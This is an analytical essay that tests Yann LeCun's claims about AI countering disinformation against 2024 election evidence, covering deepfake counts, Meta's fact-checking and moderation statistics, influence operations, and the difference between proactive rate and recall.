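# Yann LeCun's claim that AI counters disinformation, checked against the 2024 elections

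## What LeCun said about AI and disinformation

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the family of methods behind most of today's AI. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), which he wrote for a US Senate committee, outlines his career. He joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988 and worked on convolutional neural networks, which later became the dominant way for computers to recognise images. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to set up its AI research division, and in 2018 he became the company's chief AI scientist. He shared that year's Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has since left the company, and Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) calls him Meta's former AI chief.

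In 2023 and 2024, many people expected AI to flood elections with convincing falsehoods. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed in interviews, before Congress and on social media. He said that this had not happened, and that AI was the main tool for keeping falsehoods out.

LeCun's employer, Meta, had two stakes in the argument. It runs Facebook and Instagram, where political falsehoods circulate, and it releases large language models (systems that generate text) under the name Llama. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, though LeCun and Meta usually say "open source". According to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), LeCun told a Senate hearing on 19 September 2023 that Meta had given the first Llama only to researchers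 it had vetted. Meta released Llama 2 far more widely that year. Another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, pointed out that a developer can set rules for a model's use if it keeps the model on its own servers, and that open release gives up this control. One Stanford researcher compared Meta's release to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. A wave of election disinformation from open-weight models would have been a strong argument for restricting them, so LeCun's case for open release depended largely on his being right about disinformation.

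Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, while disinformation is spread with intent to deceive. Farooq and de Vreese (2025) also define disinformation by intent. LeCun tended to say "misinformation" for both. Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. A deepfake is a realistic but false image, recording or video made with AI, while a cheap fake misleads without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert campaign to sway opinion, often run through fake accounts.

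### The fear he was answering

A record number of countries were due to vote in 2024. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* put their share of the world's population at more than 41 per cent. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the September hearing, said AI tools already on the market posed two immediate dangers, a "massive undermining of trust in our elections" and the same for financial markets. He argued that people had always been able to cheat and manipulate one at a time, but AI now let them do it at almost unlimited scale. Senator Angus King worried about fakes of the senators themselves, with the right face, voice and gestures. The Munich Security Conference thought policymakers were right to be alarmed, in part because AI can generate deceptively realistic pictures and sound.

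Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, went further, telling Fortune in 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* collects other forecasts from the period, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying it, in a passage quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. According to the news summary site Improve the News, the ranking came from a survey that asked more than 1,400 experts and leaders about the next two years. They ranked climate change higher as a risk over ten years. Their fear of disinformation was the mainstream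 view when LeCun was arguing against it, but the survey did not count deepfakes.

### From "part of the answer" to "the solution"

In 2018 LeCun was much more modest about what AI could do. Facebook was then facing criticism over suspected Russian election meddling, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been telling lawmakers that AI would eventually solve such problems. In Paris that May, LeCun called AI "part of the answer, but only part", as Bloomberg's *AI 'Part of the Answer' to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says* reported. He said machine learning was already fairly effective at blocking extremist videos and identifying fake accounts, and could flag possible hate speech. But he said false news was the hardest problem, and that AI was "nowhere near" solving it.

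Context was the difficulty, because the same extremist clip can be propaganda in one post and part of a television news report in another, and a system often needs information from outside the post to tell which. Faked video worried LeCun less even then, because researchers were training systems to detect whether someone had generated or altered an image. That is a separate task from checking claims, since a detector may find traces of generation in the image file itself, but judging whether a claim about a candidate is false requires information about the candidate.

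By 2023 he had a second argument. On 30 July LeCun (2023) shared on X a remark by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan argued that bad actors have little trouble making misinformation, but their bottleneck is distributing it and persuading people, and AI had made neither of those two steps easier. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same case in AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, where they write that generative AI lowers costs for bad actors but gives them no new capabilities.

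LeCun's most direct denial that the threat had arrived came in *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview with TIME. Asked about critics of Meta's open release, he said that open generative models had been around for several years and that nobody had seen "massive generation of disinformation", cyberattacks or lethal pathogens from them. He compared such scenarios to the plots of James Bond villains. He acknowledged that some people would misuse AI, as some had misused the printing press, but thought the benefits were worth the risk.

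He told the Senate much the same in September. Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could know if releasing a model was a good idea. LeCun replied in part that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". He had conceded in his written testimony that bad actors would try to use AI to spread misinformation.

LeCun made the claim that AI counters disinformation near the end of that hearing, when Warner asked whether the public should simply trust AI companies to test their own products. LeCun replied that social networks had had side effects that nobody predicted, perhaps out of naivety, but that companies had mostly fixed them as soon as they could. He said that every attempt to corrupt elections now met a countermeasure, as did deepfakes and dangerous misinformation. All these countermeasures made "massive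 use of AI", he said, so AI was less the problem than "really the solution".

LeCun's evidence was narrower than his conclusion. He cited five years of progress in taking down objectionable content, with terrorist propaganda as his example. In 2018, he had said that AI did similar work fairly well but that dealing with false news was beyond its abilities. He gave the senators no figures on false news.

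LeCun said the defence should keep winning because there are "considerably more good people", and they are better educated and have more resources. Ding was not fully persuaded. He answered that even when everyone means well, AI systems can fail in ways their makers never intended.

Warner then pressed his worry about volume. Ding thought senators might do better to strengthen the news media, so that journalists could check false claims produced by AI, than to dwell on the technology. LeCun suggested ways to trace where content comes from, such as watermarks for images and audio, though he said they do not work for text. He also repeated Narayanan's argument that the main trouble lies more in spreading misinformation than in creating it. For LeCun, this fitted with his claim that AI counters disinformation, since a platform's moderation systems act on the spread. But if persuading people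 is hard, a good deal of disinformation will fail whether or not AI is used against it.

He was a little more guarded in his posts on X that autumn. In one, he called AI "often the best countermeasure" to disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. The post is in an archive on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The archive has no dates, but neighbouring posts discuss President Biden's executive order on AI, which puts this one at about the beginning of November 2023. In December he told WIRED that AI mitigates attempts to corrupt the electoral system.

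LeCun made the most ambitious version of this claim in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI so persuasive that a government could use it as a weapon. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he replies that everything people do online will in future pass through a personal AI assistant. A propaganda system built for Vladimir Putin would therefore have to get past a voter's assistant before it could reach the voter. LeCun said the assistant would be at least as smart as the propaganda system, would recognise the attempt, and would hide it from the voter "like a spam filter".

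LeCun's argument depends largely on the assistant being a match for the attacker. He expected it to be, because he thought breakthroughs spread through industry too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead in AI for long. He recalled that others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, within three months. He said bad people will not have better technology than good people, so it will be "my good AI against your bad AI". But equal technology is not enough for the filter to work, because the assistant also has to judge whether a political message is true or manipulative, which is the same problem as in 2018. Six months earlier, he had told senators that language models were not very good at producing factually correct text, so he was counting on better systems that did not exist yet.

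At a Meta event in London in April 2024, LeCun said that "every single one of our interactions" would go through an assistant in the near future (*Meta leaders say they're not seeing AI election disinformation*, The Star, 2024). Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says in *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears* that LeCun also argued that open models would fix the disinformation problem, because everyone could use them to build tools to recognise what is false or machine-made. Hammond called this argument "somewhat self-serving", given Meta's business. He was more critical of Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, for saying there was little cause for worry because little had happened so far. Hammond recalled that some US states had reasoned the same way in the first weeks of COVID-19.

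LeCun acknowledged weak points when interviewers asked about them. He told TIME that hate-speech detection on Facebook was "far from perfect" and that every violating post the systems let through was a failure. In the same answer he said that automatic detection of hate speech had been about 25 per cent five years earlier, and that the share taken down automatically had reached 95 per cent by the previous year. The 95 per cent figure doesn't show how much hate speech the systems missed. He also said there was "no question" that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside the company.

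### Four claims, and what would test them

Taken together, the statements make four claims. They are logically separate, and he could be right about one and wrong about the next.

1. Mass disinformation made with AI has not appeared. In 2023 this was an observation about the years up to then, and neither to TIME nor to the Senate did LeCun forecast how the 2024 elections would go. They are the natural test all the same, since that is when the people he was answering expected the wave. Low counts of AI-made fakes, especially beside the number of cheap fakes, would support him. Deepfakes that reached large audiences in many countries would count against him, and so would influence operations that owed their reach to generated text. Low counts do have a blind spot: nobody counts the fakes that nobody recognises.

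2. AI is the main defence. This too was a claim about the present, and it needs different evidence, because a quiet election can have many causes. The statistic that platforms usually publish is the proactive rate: of the content a platform acted on, the share its own systems found before a user reported it. The more telling number is recall, the share of all the violating content on the platform that was caught. High recall on election falsehoods would be good evidence for LeCun. It would also help him if falsehoods spread further on platforms with weaker systems. The claim would be in trouble if human investigators and journalists had found most of the important cases, or if the fakes had failed simply because few people saw or believed them. Narayanan's argument, which LeCun endorsed, makes that last outcome quite likely.

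3. Defenders keep the advantage because they have more people and more resources. LeCun put no date on this one. It holds only where defenders actually spend those resources on defence, and Fortune was reporting by December 2023 that social media companies which had once invested heavily in correcting falsehoods had shifted their priorities. Signs in his favour would be platforms catching operations earlier and more cheaply as models improve. Shrinking safety teams would tell against him, as would attackers who gain more from free models than defenders do.

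4. Personal assistants will filter out persuasion. Only here did LeCun make a plain forecast with something like a date, and the date moved. In September 2023 he told the Senate that assistants would stand between people and the digital world in perhaps "a decade or two", adding that the number might be wrong. Seven months later, in London, it was the near future. On either timetable the 2024 elections came too early for a full test. What would bear him out is people getting their news and messages through assistants that reliably catch manipulation. Assistants that repeat falsehoods, or that sway their own users, would be evidence the other way. Hammond, who agreed that assistants would come to mediate everything, was already asking whose point of view they would carry.

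## How much AI-made disinformation appeared in the 2024 elections

Researchers who tracked the use of AI in the 2024 elections found between 78 and 215 incidents worldwide, depending on what they counted. Those who compared AI fakes with other falsehoods found that the AI fakes were a small share. These findings mostly support LeCun's claim that mass disinformation made with AI had not appeared. But nearly all the counts are based on what journalists and fact-checkers noticed, and even a low total can include a fake that did real damage in one place.

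### What researchers counted

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not flood elections with falsehoods, and LeCun had endorsed Narayanan's version of the argument. In a study for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked the prediction against all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 cases. In 19 of these, candidates or supporters were improving their campaign material. Other people used AI for parody, and journalists in Venezuela had AI avatars present the news to avoid government retaliation.

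Of the 39 deceptive cases worldwide, four were financial scams and 35 were about politics. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making any one of them without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. This is a good argument that nobody needed AI to make these particular fakes, but a thousand videos at that price would be expensive. A database of publicly known cases would also tend to miss fakes made in bulk, such as a thousand cheap posts from fake accounts.

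Other trackers showed a similar mix of uses. Purdue University researchers interviewed for the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that most of the political deepfakes in their database were satire (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*). *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined two trackers and found uses ranging from informing and dissenting to defaming and impersonating.

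The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US think tank, kept a longer list. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* counts 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, 69 per cent of them with AI-generated audio. GMF began the list in September 2023, just before Slovakia's election, when fake recordings of a liberal party leader seemed to catch him discussing vote rigging and higher beer prices. According to the *Spitting Images* methodology page, GMF listed a deepfake only if news media, fact-checkers or other experts had covered it, and looked mainly at English-language media. It left out AI-generated text and counted a campaign of several fakes with the same story only once.

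Kapoor and Narayanan considered 78 a surprisingly low number and acknowledged that the database might have many gaps. They pointed out that GMF's total was similar. That similarity is weaker support than it seems, because both lists include only cases that became public, so they would miss many of the same ones. Researchers at DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, encountered another gap because campaigns often have little reason to disclose that they used AI.

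The totals depend heavily on who is counting. In the British election, GMF found four deepfakes, while the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, as the engineering body IET (2024) reported. CETaS found 11 more in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Even 16 cases is very few for a national campaign.

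The largest of these counts comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and lists 215 incidents, an average of about four per country. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one. CETaS found a much lower share in May 2024, with examples of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London (2024). However, many of those elections had not yet taken place, and IPIE counted any political use of generative AI, whether or not it interfered with anything.

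IPIE also classed 69 per cent of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan judged only half of theirs deceptive, but the two figures measure different things. IPIE built its database from media reports, and said in its press release, IPIE (2025), that the incidents "were portrayed as" harmful and that the effect of AI on any particular election remains hard to measure. Reporters are probably also keener to write about a malicious fake than about a translated speech. It may be more worrying that 46 per cent of the incidents had no known source. IPIE traced 25 per cent to candidates and parties and 20 per cent to foreign actors, but either group's true share could be much higher.

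### AI fakes beside other falsehoods

None of these totals measures what share of the false material in circulation came from AI. A better source for that is the News Literacy Project, a US education nonprofit that collected viral falsehoods of every kind about the presidential race. Its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* reports that 6 per cent of the 941 examples (about 56) involved AI. In 147 examples, people asserted something false without offering any evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the project's finding that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content. They also cite an Indian fact-checker who reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and they put the ratio in Bangladesh at more than 20 to one.

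Such ratios can leave out fakes that fact-checkers did not review. Rahman and Dip (2024) gathered 200 reports that four fact-checking organisations published between the announcement of Bangladesh's January 2024 election and polling day. These covered 157 separate items, three of which were deepfake videos. Fake recordings of politicians' phone calls had also circulated on Facebook, but fact-checkers did not review them because they did not go viral, so they are not in the study. Rahman and Dip suspect that the main opposition party's boycott made the result predictable and left little reason to sway anyone, which would make the election an easy test of LeCun's claim. Islam reports that before Bangladesh's next election, in February 2026, the fact-checking group Dismislab documented over 800 AI-generated videos in about two weeks.

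CETaS found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed an election result. But it did find "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the United States than in elections earlier in the year, as quoted in a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent deepfakes spread. One, a parody video of Kamala Harris, peaked after Elon Musk reshared it. Another falsely showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Four of the ten accounts that did most to spread it belonged to news providers or a fact-checking organisation. The media clearly reported that it was a deepfake, but spread it further by doing so.

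One fake reposted by a famous person can matter more than dozens of other fakes on a list, but outsiders can seldom see how many people a fake reached. For this reason, Stockwell (2025), lead author of the CETaS report, called in *Lessons Learned* for researchers to get better access to platform data.

### Meta's figure of less than 1 per cent

Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) covered major elections in places including the United States, India, Britain and the European Union. It reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all fact-checked misinformation during those election periods. Clegg concluded that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way".

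The figure comes from ratings by Meta's fact-checking partners. As Clegg words it, the figure is AI content on elections, politics and social topics as a share of all fact-checked misinformation, whatever its subject. A false claim about a cancer cure would then lower the AI share. This may partly explain why Meta's figure is so far below the News Literacy Project's 6 per cent, which covers a single presidential race.

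Neither the numerator nor the denominator includes posts that nobody checked. If fact-checkers rated a post false without realising that AI had made it, it would count as ordinary misinformation, and they would often be unable to tell whether AI had written a text. Private messages are mostly missing too. GMF found that many of the deepfakes it examined first spread through WhatsApp groups rather than public posts. Meta owns WhatsApp but encrypts the messages, so fact-checkers depend on users to send them suspicious material. In India, users could do this through a tipline that Meta helped set up.

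The percentage also doesn't reflect audience size. PetaPixel's *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024) noted that Clegg did not discuss how many views the AI content had received. A fake that ten million people saw could count the same as one that a hundred saw. Clegg didn't give the total number of fact-checked posts either, so nobody outside Meta can calculate the number of fakes from the percentage.

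Some of the errors could have inflated Meta's figure, since fact-checkers may have sought out AI fakes in a year when many people were worried about them. Even if the true share was ten times Meta's figure, at least nine in ten false posts would have been made without AI. The figure is decent evidence that AI fakes didn't flood Facebook and Instagram, but it is very little help in judging how much harm they did.

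### Influence operations

Lists of deepfakes are a poor guide to influence operations, which may need a lot of ordinary text for fake accounts and websites. Companies and intelligence agencies that investigate the people behind the accounts provide better evidence. Clegg reported that Meta took down around 20 new covert operations in 2024, and that the operators had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and output from generative AI. Most of the networks that Meta disrupted struggled to attract real followers, and some used fake likes to look more popular.

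Clegg also said that several operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. US intelligence linked fake videos about the US election to Russia, and these appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. Meta's evidence of small audiences therefore applies mainly to its own apps.

OpenAI, which can see what people ask its models to produce, reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. It said it had no evidence that its models had helped them build viral audiences. Microsoft's threat analysts reported in August 2024 that nearly all the groups they followed had tried to use AI content, but that many had gone back to simple edits, mislabelled material and false claims under trusted logos (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2024).

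The US intelligence agencies came to much the same view. The *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) judged that generative AI was speeding up and improving parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, and had released it to varying degrees. Iranian operators used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China used it to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not in any specific operation to influence the election's outcome. An ODNI official called AI an "accelerant" at a briefing reported by Michigan Public (2024).

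Russia did not need AI for some of its better-known fakes. ODNI judged that Russian influence actors had staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. Tuquero lists that video among operations that relied on performers rather than AI. ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also jointly blamed Russian actors for a video that falsely showed someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania.

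After the vote, Easterly (2024) said in *Statement from CISA Director Easterly on the Security of the 2024 Elections* that CISA had no evidence of malicious activity with a material impact on election infrastructure. The statement is about the systems that run the vote and does not mention AI or persuasion, though people sometimes read such statements as a verdict on disinformation.

There are a few signs of more automated campaigns. CETaS described one that used AI-enhanced software to create fake X users that could post and like each other's posts. Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* reports that Russian-linked Facebook pages spread xenophobic AI images in Britain. These cases show that operators were using AI in 2024, but not that it won them a large audience, which would have been the strongest evidence against LeCun's claim.

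### Romania's annulled vote

Romania looks like the most obvious counterexample. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* reported that the authorities were investigating whether fake accounts or poor enforcement on TikTok had helped him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

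In its ruling, the court objected to the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, and to undeclared funding. But it did not identify a deepfake or other AI-made item that had misled voters, and the main allegations concerned coordinated accounts and paid promotion. So the case is strong evidence that online manipulation can upset an election, but weak evidence that generative AI can. AI may still have played some part, since AI-written comments from fake accounts would be hard to recognise. Meta's figures don't help, because Clegg does not name Romania among the elections they cover.

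### Harm that the totals miss

The most famous AI fake of the year spread by phone rather than on a social network. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. Tuquero reports that a political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, soon banned AI-generated voices in robocalls and fined the consultant $6 million. He also faced 13 felony charges in New Hampshire, where a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

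Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording, and that it is unclear how many people would believe the president was calling them personally. Both points seem fair, but at $1 a recording, almost anyone could afford to make another. Tuquero notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

Two lesser-known fakes in Bangladesh may be a stronger case for serious harm. Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* describes deepfake videos in which two independent candidates, Beauty Begum and Abdullah Nahid Nigar, appeared to withdraw and ask voters to support someone else. The wording was very similar, and the two Facebook pages that spread the videos had started on the same day. Many commenters seemed to believe the videos. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them. Nigar won and Begum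 lost, though nobody has shown that the video caused Begum's defeat. These videos are two of only a handful of deepfakes in a national count, and that low number makes the problem in Bangladesh look small.

Sexual deepfakes can harm the women they depict even when viewers know the videos are fake, so counting false claims doesn't capture this harm. Stockwell told a UK parliamentary committee that people had made deepfake pornography of female politicians during the 2024 election. Many targets said they were distressed, and Stockwell warned that such attacks could discourage women from standing. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) reported that explicit AI videos of several female leaders also circulated widely in that country. According to the Munich Security Conference, an estimated 90 per cent of all deepfakes are non-consensual sexual material of women.

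AI also gave politicians a new way to deny real evidence. Trump falsely claimed that AI had generated a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Harris supporters. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible". News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* records a similar attempt to dismiss an authentic photograph of Trump-supporting relatives of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate.

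A Reform UK candidate in Britain had a profile picture that looked AI-edited, and people online decided that he did not exist. He was a real person, and Stockwell says he received online abuse because of the rumour.

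## What AI systems did to find and remove disinformation

LeCun also claimed that AI was the main defence against disinformation. Most of the published evidence comes from Meta, and it suggests that AI did much of the work but not the central task of deciding what was false. On Facebook and Instagram, people made that decision, and software picked out suspicious posts and found copies of known falsehoods.

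### How a false post gets a label

Meta's software first assesses a post, such as one that falsely says a candidate once went to prison. According to *How fact-checking works*, Meta's description of the process outside the United States, the software uses people's responses to the post, including whether they flag it as false or express disbelief in the comments. If the software predicts that the post is misinformation, Meta may show it lower in people's feeds until a fact-checker has reviewed it. Meta ran a similar process in the US until 2025.

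These signals reflect readers' reactions to a claim, which are weak evidence of whether it is true. Someone may mark an accurate story as false because they dislike the page that posted it. "There are no clean signals about false news," the product manager Antonia Woodford says in Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018).

A fact-checker from an independent organisation then finds out whether the candidate went to prison, which may involve calling sources, consulting public data or authenticating a video. This step needs evidence from outside the post, and Kahn (2021) reported in *Can A.I. help Facebook cure its disinformation problem?* that the step still required human fact-checkers.

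Once the fact-checker has rated the post false, software looks for copies. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes SimSearchNet++, a model that can recognise an image even after someone has cropped it, blurred it or taken a screenshot of it. Matching can extend one fact-check to many copies of a claim. In an example from Facebook's *Seeing the Truth* (2018), a French fact-checker debunked the claim that pricking a stroke victim's finger with a needle could save their life. Facebook then found more than 1,400 links, on over 20 domains, that spread the same claim.

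Matching works less well when people reword a claim. Meta generally doesn't label a post that merely resembles a known falsehood, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. Facebook built systems to recognise that "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe" mean the same thing, but in 2020 it sent such variations to fact-checkers for review. A campaign that used a language model to write the same lie in many ways could create a lot of extra work for fact-checkers.

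Finally, Meta labels the post and its copies and shows them to fewer people. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reported that rating an article false cut its future views by over 80 per cent on average. Meta also reported that 95 per cent of the time, people who saw a warning label did not go on to view the content. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of people who skip similar posts without a label. Neither figure covers the views a post receives before anyone checks it.

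Between March 2020 and that year's US election, Facebook displayed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content. Fact-checkers could not have found that many posts by hand, so AI clearly helped apply their work to more posts. But Kahn reports that the most shared content on Facebook just before the election was unsubstantiated claims of voting irregularities, with Donald Trump's own posts at the top. The Irish news site The Journal (2025) pointed out that Meta doesn't allow its fact-checkers to label posts by politicians or election candidates, so the software has no fact-checker's rating to match against a candidate's own falsehoods.

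Facebook also used AI to choose what people saw, and this often worked against the moderation systems. Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that models built to maximise likes, comments and shares also favoured controversy and misinformation. A former engineering manager told Hao that Facebook discarded new models, including those meant to catch content that broke its rules, if they reduced engagement too much. Some of the falsehoods that AI helped to contain had probably spread because of AI.

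### The rise from 25 to 95 per cent

LeCun told TIME that Facebook's progress against hate speech was "totally due to AI". His figures closely match those in Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*: 23.6 per cent at the end of 2017 and about 95 per cent in 2020. These are proactive rates, which differ from recall:

Proactive rate = posts acted on that the platform found before users reported them ÷ all posts acted on

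Recall = violating posts that the platform caught ÷ all violating posts

Suppose users put up 100,000 posts that break the rules. The platform removes 5,000 posts, and its software found 4,750 of these before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 4,750 ÷ 5,000, or 95 per cent. But even if every removal was correct, recall (the share of violating posts that the platform removes) is only 5 per cent, and 95,000 violating posts stay up.

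The proactive rate can rise while moderation gets worse. If the platform makes reporting harder, users' reports might lead to 50 removals instead of 250. The proactive rate then rises to 99 per cent (4,750 ÷ 4,800), while recall falls to 4.8 per cent.

Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021 (Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* carries the opening of the report). In 2019, Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes inflated AI's apparent success in the company's public statistics.

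The documents also contained estimates of how much the systems missed. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for 2 per cent of the views of hate speech on the platform. The engineer thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10 to 20 per cent without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3 to 5 per cent, and estimated that the systems removed 0.6 per cent of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. The hate-speech estimates count views rather than posts and cover only automated removals, so they do not quite measure recall. They are still far below the proactive rate of 97 per cent that Facebook had published for the end of 2020.

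Facebook's vice-president of integrity, Guy Rosen, rejected the suggestion that the company had misrepresented its progress. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence was a better measure. Prevalence is the share of content views that are of violating content, which Facebook estimates by having reviewers label a sample of what people saw. By this measure, hate speech had fallen from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views in the third quarter of 2020 to about 0.05 per cent, or five views in every 10,000. Rosen added that the systems could still show a post to fewer people when their confidence score was too low to remove it.

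This is a fair reply. The 95,000 remaining posts in the example would do much less harm if hardly anyone saw them, and prevalence includes the posts that the systems missed, so its fall is better evidence for LeCun's claim than the rise to 95 per cent. But prevalence can also fall because people post less hate speech or because the rules change. Rosen credited AI with "a significant portion" of the drop, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

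The arithmetic behind the 95 per cent seems sound, as Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) notes that the auditing firm EY found the company's enforcement metrics fairly stated. But LeCun overstated what the figure shows when he described it as the share of hate speech "taken down automatically". It covers what Facebook found before users reported it, including posts that a person then had to judge. Kantor explains that AI often acted on the straightforward cases, while human reviewers handled those that depended on context.

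Even excellent recall on hate speech would be weak evidence of how well AI finds disinformation, because a reviewer can often recognise a slur from the post alone. Measuring recall for false news would also be much harder, because someone would have to fact-check a large random sample of posts. The closest figure in Kahn's article is 90 per cent for "election suppression, misinformation, and threats" around the 2018 US election. That is another proactive rate, and it covers threats as well as falsehoods.

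### Fake accounts, refused images and watermarks

A platform can remove fake accounts by looking for suspicious behaviour, such as many accounts acting together under false identities, without working out whether their posts are true. Clegg said that Meta investigated covert influence operations this way, and that the operators' use of AI had therefore not made them harder to disrupt. AI should be better suited to detecting such behaviour than to judging political claims.

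Meta publishes a proactive rate for fake accounts too, but acknowledges in *Proactive rate* that the metric can rise without the technology improving. If spammers share ten million posts with the same malicious link and Meta spots the link before users do, the rate goes up.

Better evidence comes from Meta's efforts against Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated news and government websites. Clegg said that Meta stopped the vast majority of its attempts to target the US in October and November 2024 before any user saw the content. The operation largely gave up posting links to its websites on Meta's apps. This success against election disinformation is probably the best one for LeCun's case, but Clegg did not say how much of it depended on AI. Meta had identified more than 6,000 of the operation's web domains since 2022 and blocked people from sharing them, which can be done with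 a simple list. Meta also had around 40,000 people working on safety, according to its *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet*.

Companies can also try to stop people from making fakes. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz or Joe Biden. Each refusal didn't necessarily prevent a deepfake, because many requests may have been jokes or repeated attempts by the same person, and anyone set on making a fake could use another generator. Refusals are especially weak protection with open-weight models, which people can change to remove them, so this defence is hard to reconcile with LeCun's case for open release.

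Another approach is to mark AI content so that people or software can recognise it later. In 2023, Senator Angus King asked LeCun whether companies could watermark AI-generated images. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript, LeCun said this was technically feasible but would require the whole industry to adopt a common standard and people to use products that followed it. Researchers had tried to hide watermarks in text by changing how often certain words appeared, but LeCun called the results "very far from perfect". He thought whoever posted a text should be responsible for it. Senator James Lankford said that the United Arab Emirates had also released an open model and that Congress could not require its makers to add watermarks.

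A watermark also shows only where an image came from, so checking for one can flag an honest campaign poster made with AI and miss a real photograph with a false caption.

Meta's AI labels may also have lowered its fact-checking figure of less than 1 per cent. Fact-checkers can rate misleading AI media as "Altered", but Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* excludes media that already carries one of the company's AI labels or watermarks from that rating. If the same rule applied in 2024, some misleading AI images would not have received it.

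### Deepfake detectors

Software that recognises AI-made media without a watermark would be a more direct test of LeCun's idea of good AI against bad AI. Facebook had such a system by 2020, which combined eight neural networks and was trained on 100,000 videos. When it found a new kind of deepfake, Facebook generated similar examples to train it further.

Detectors tend to do well in the laboratory and much worse on fakes that people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark from the detection organisation TrueMedia.org and several universities and other groups, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

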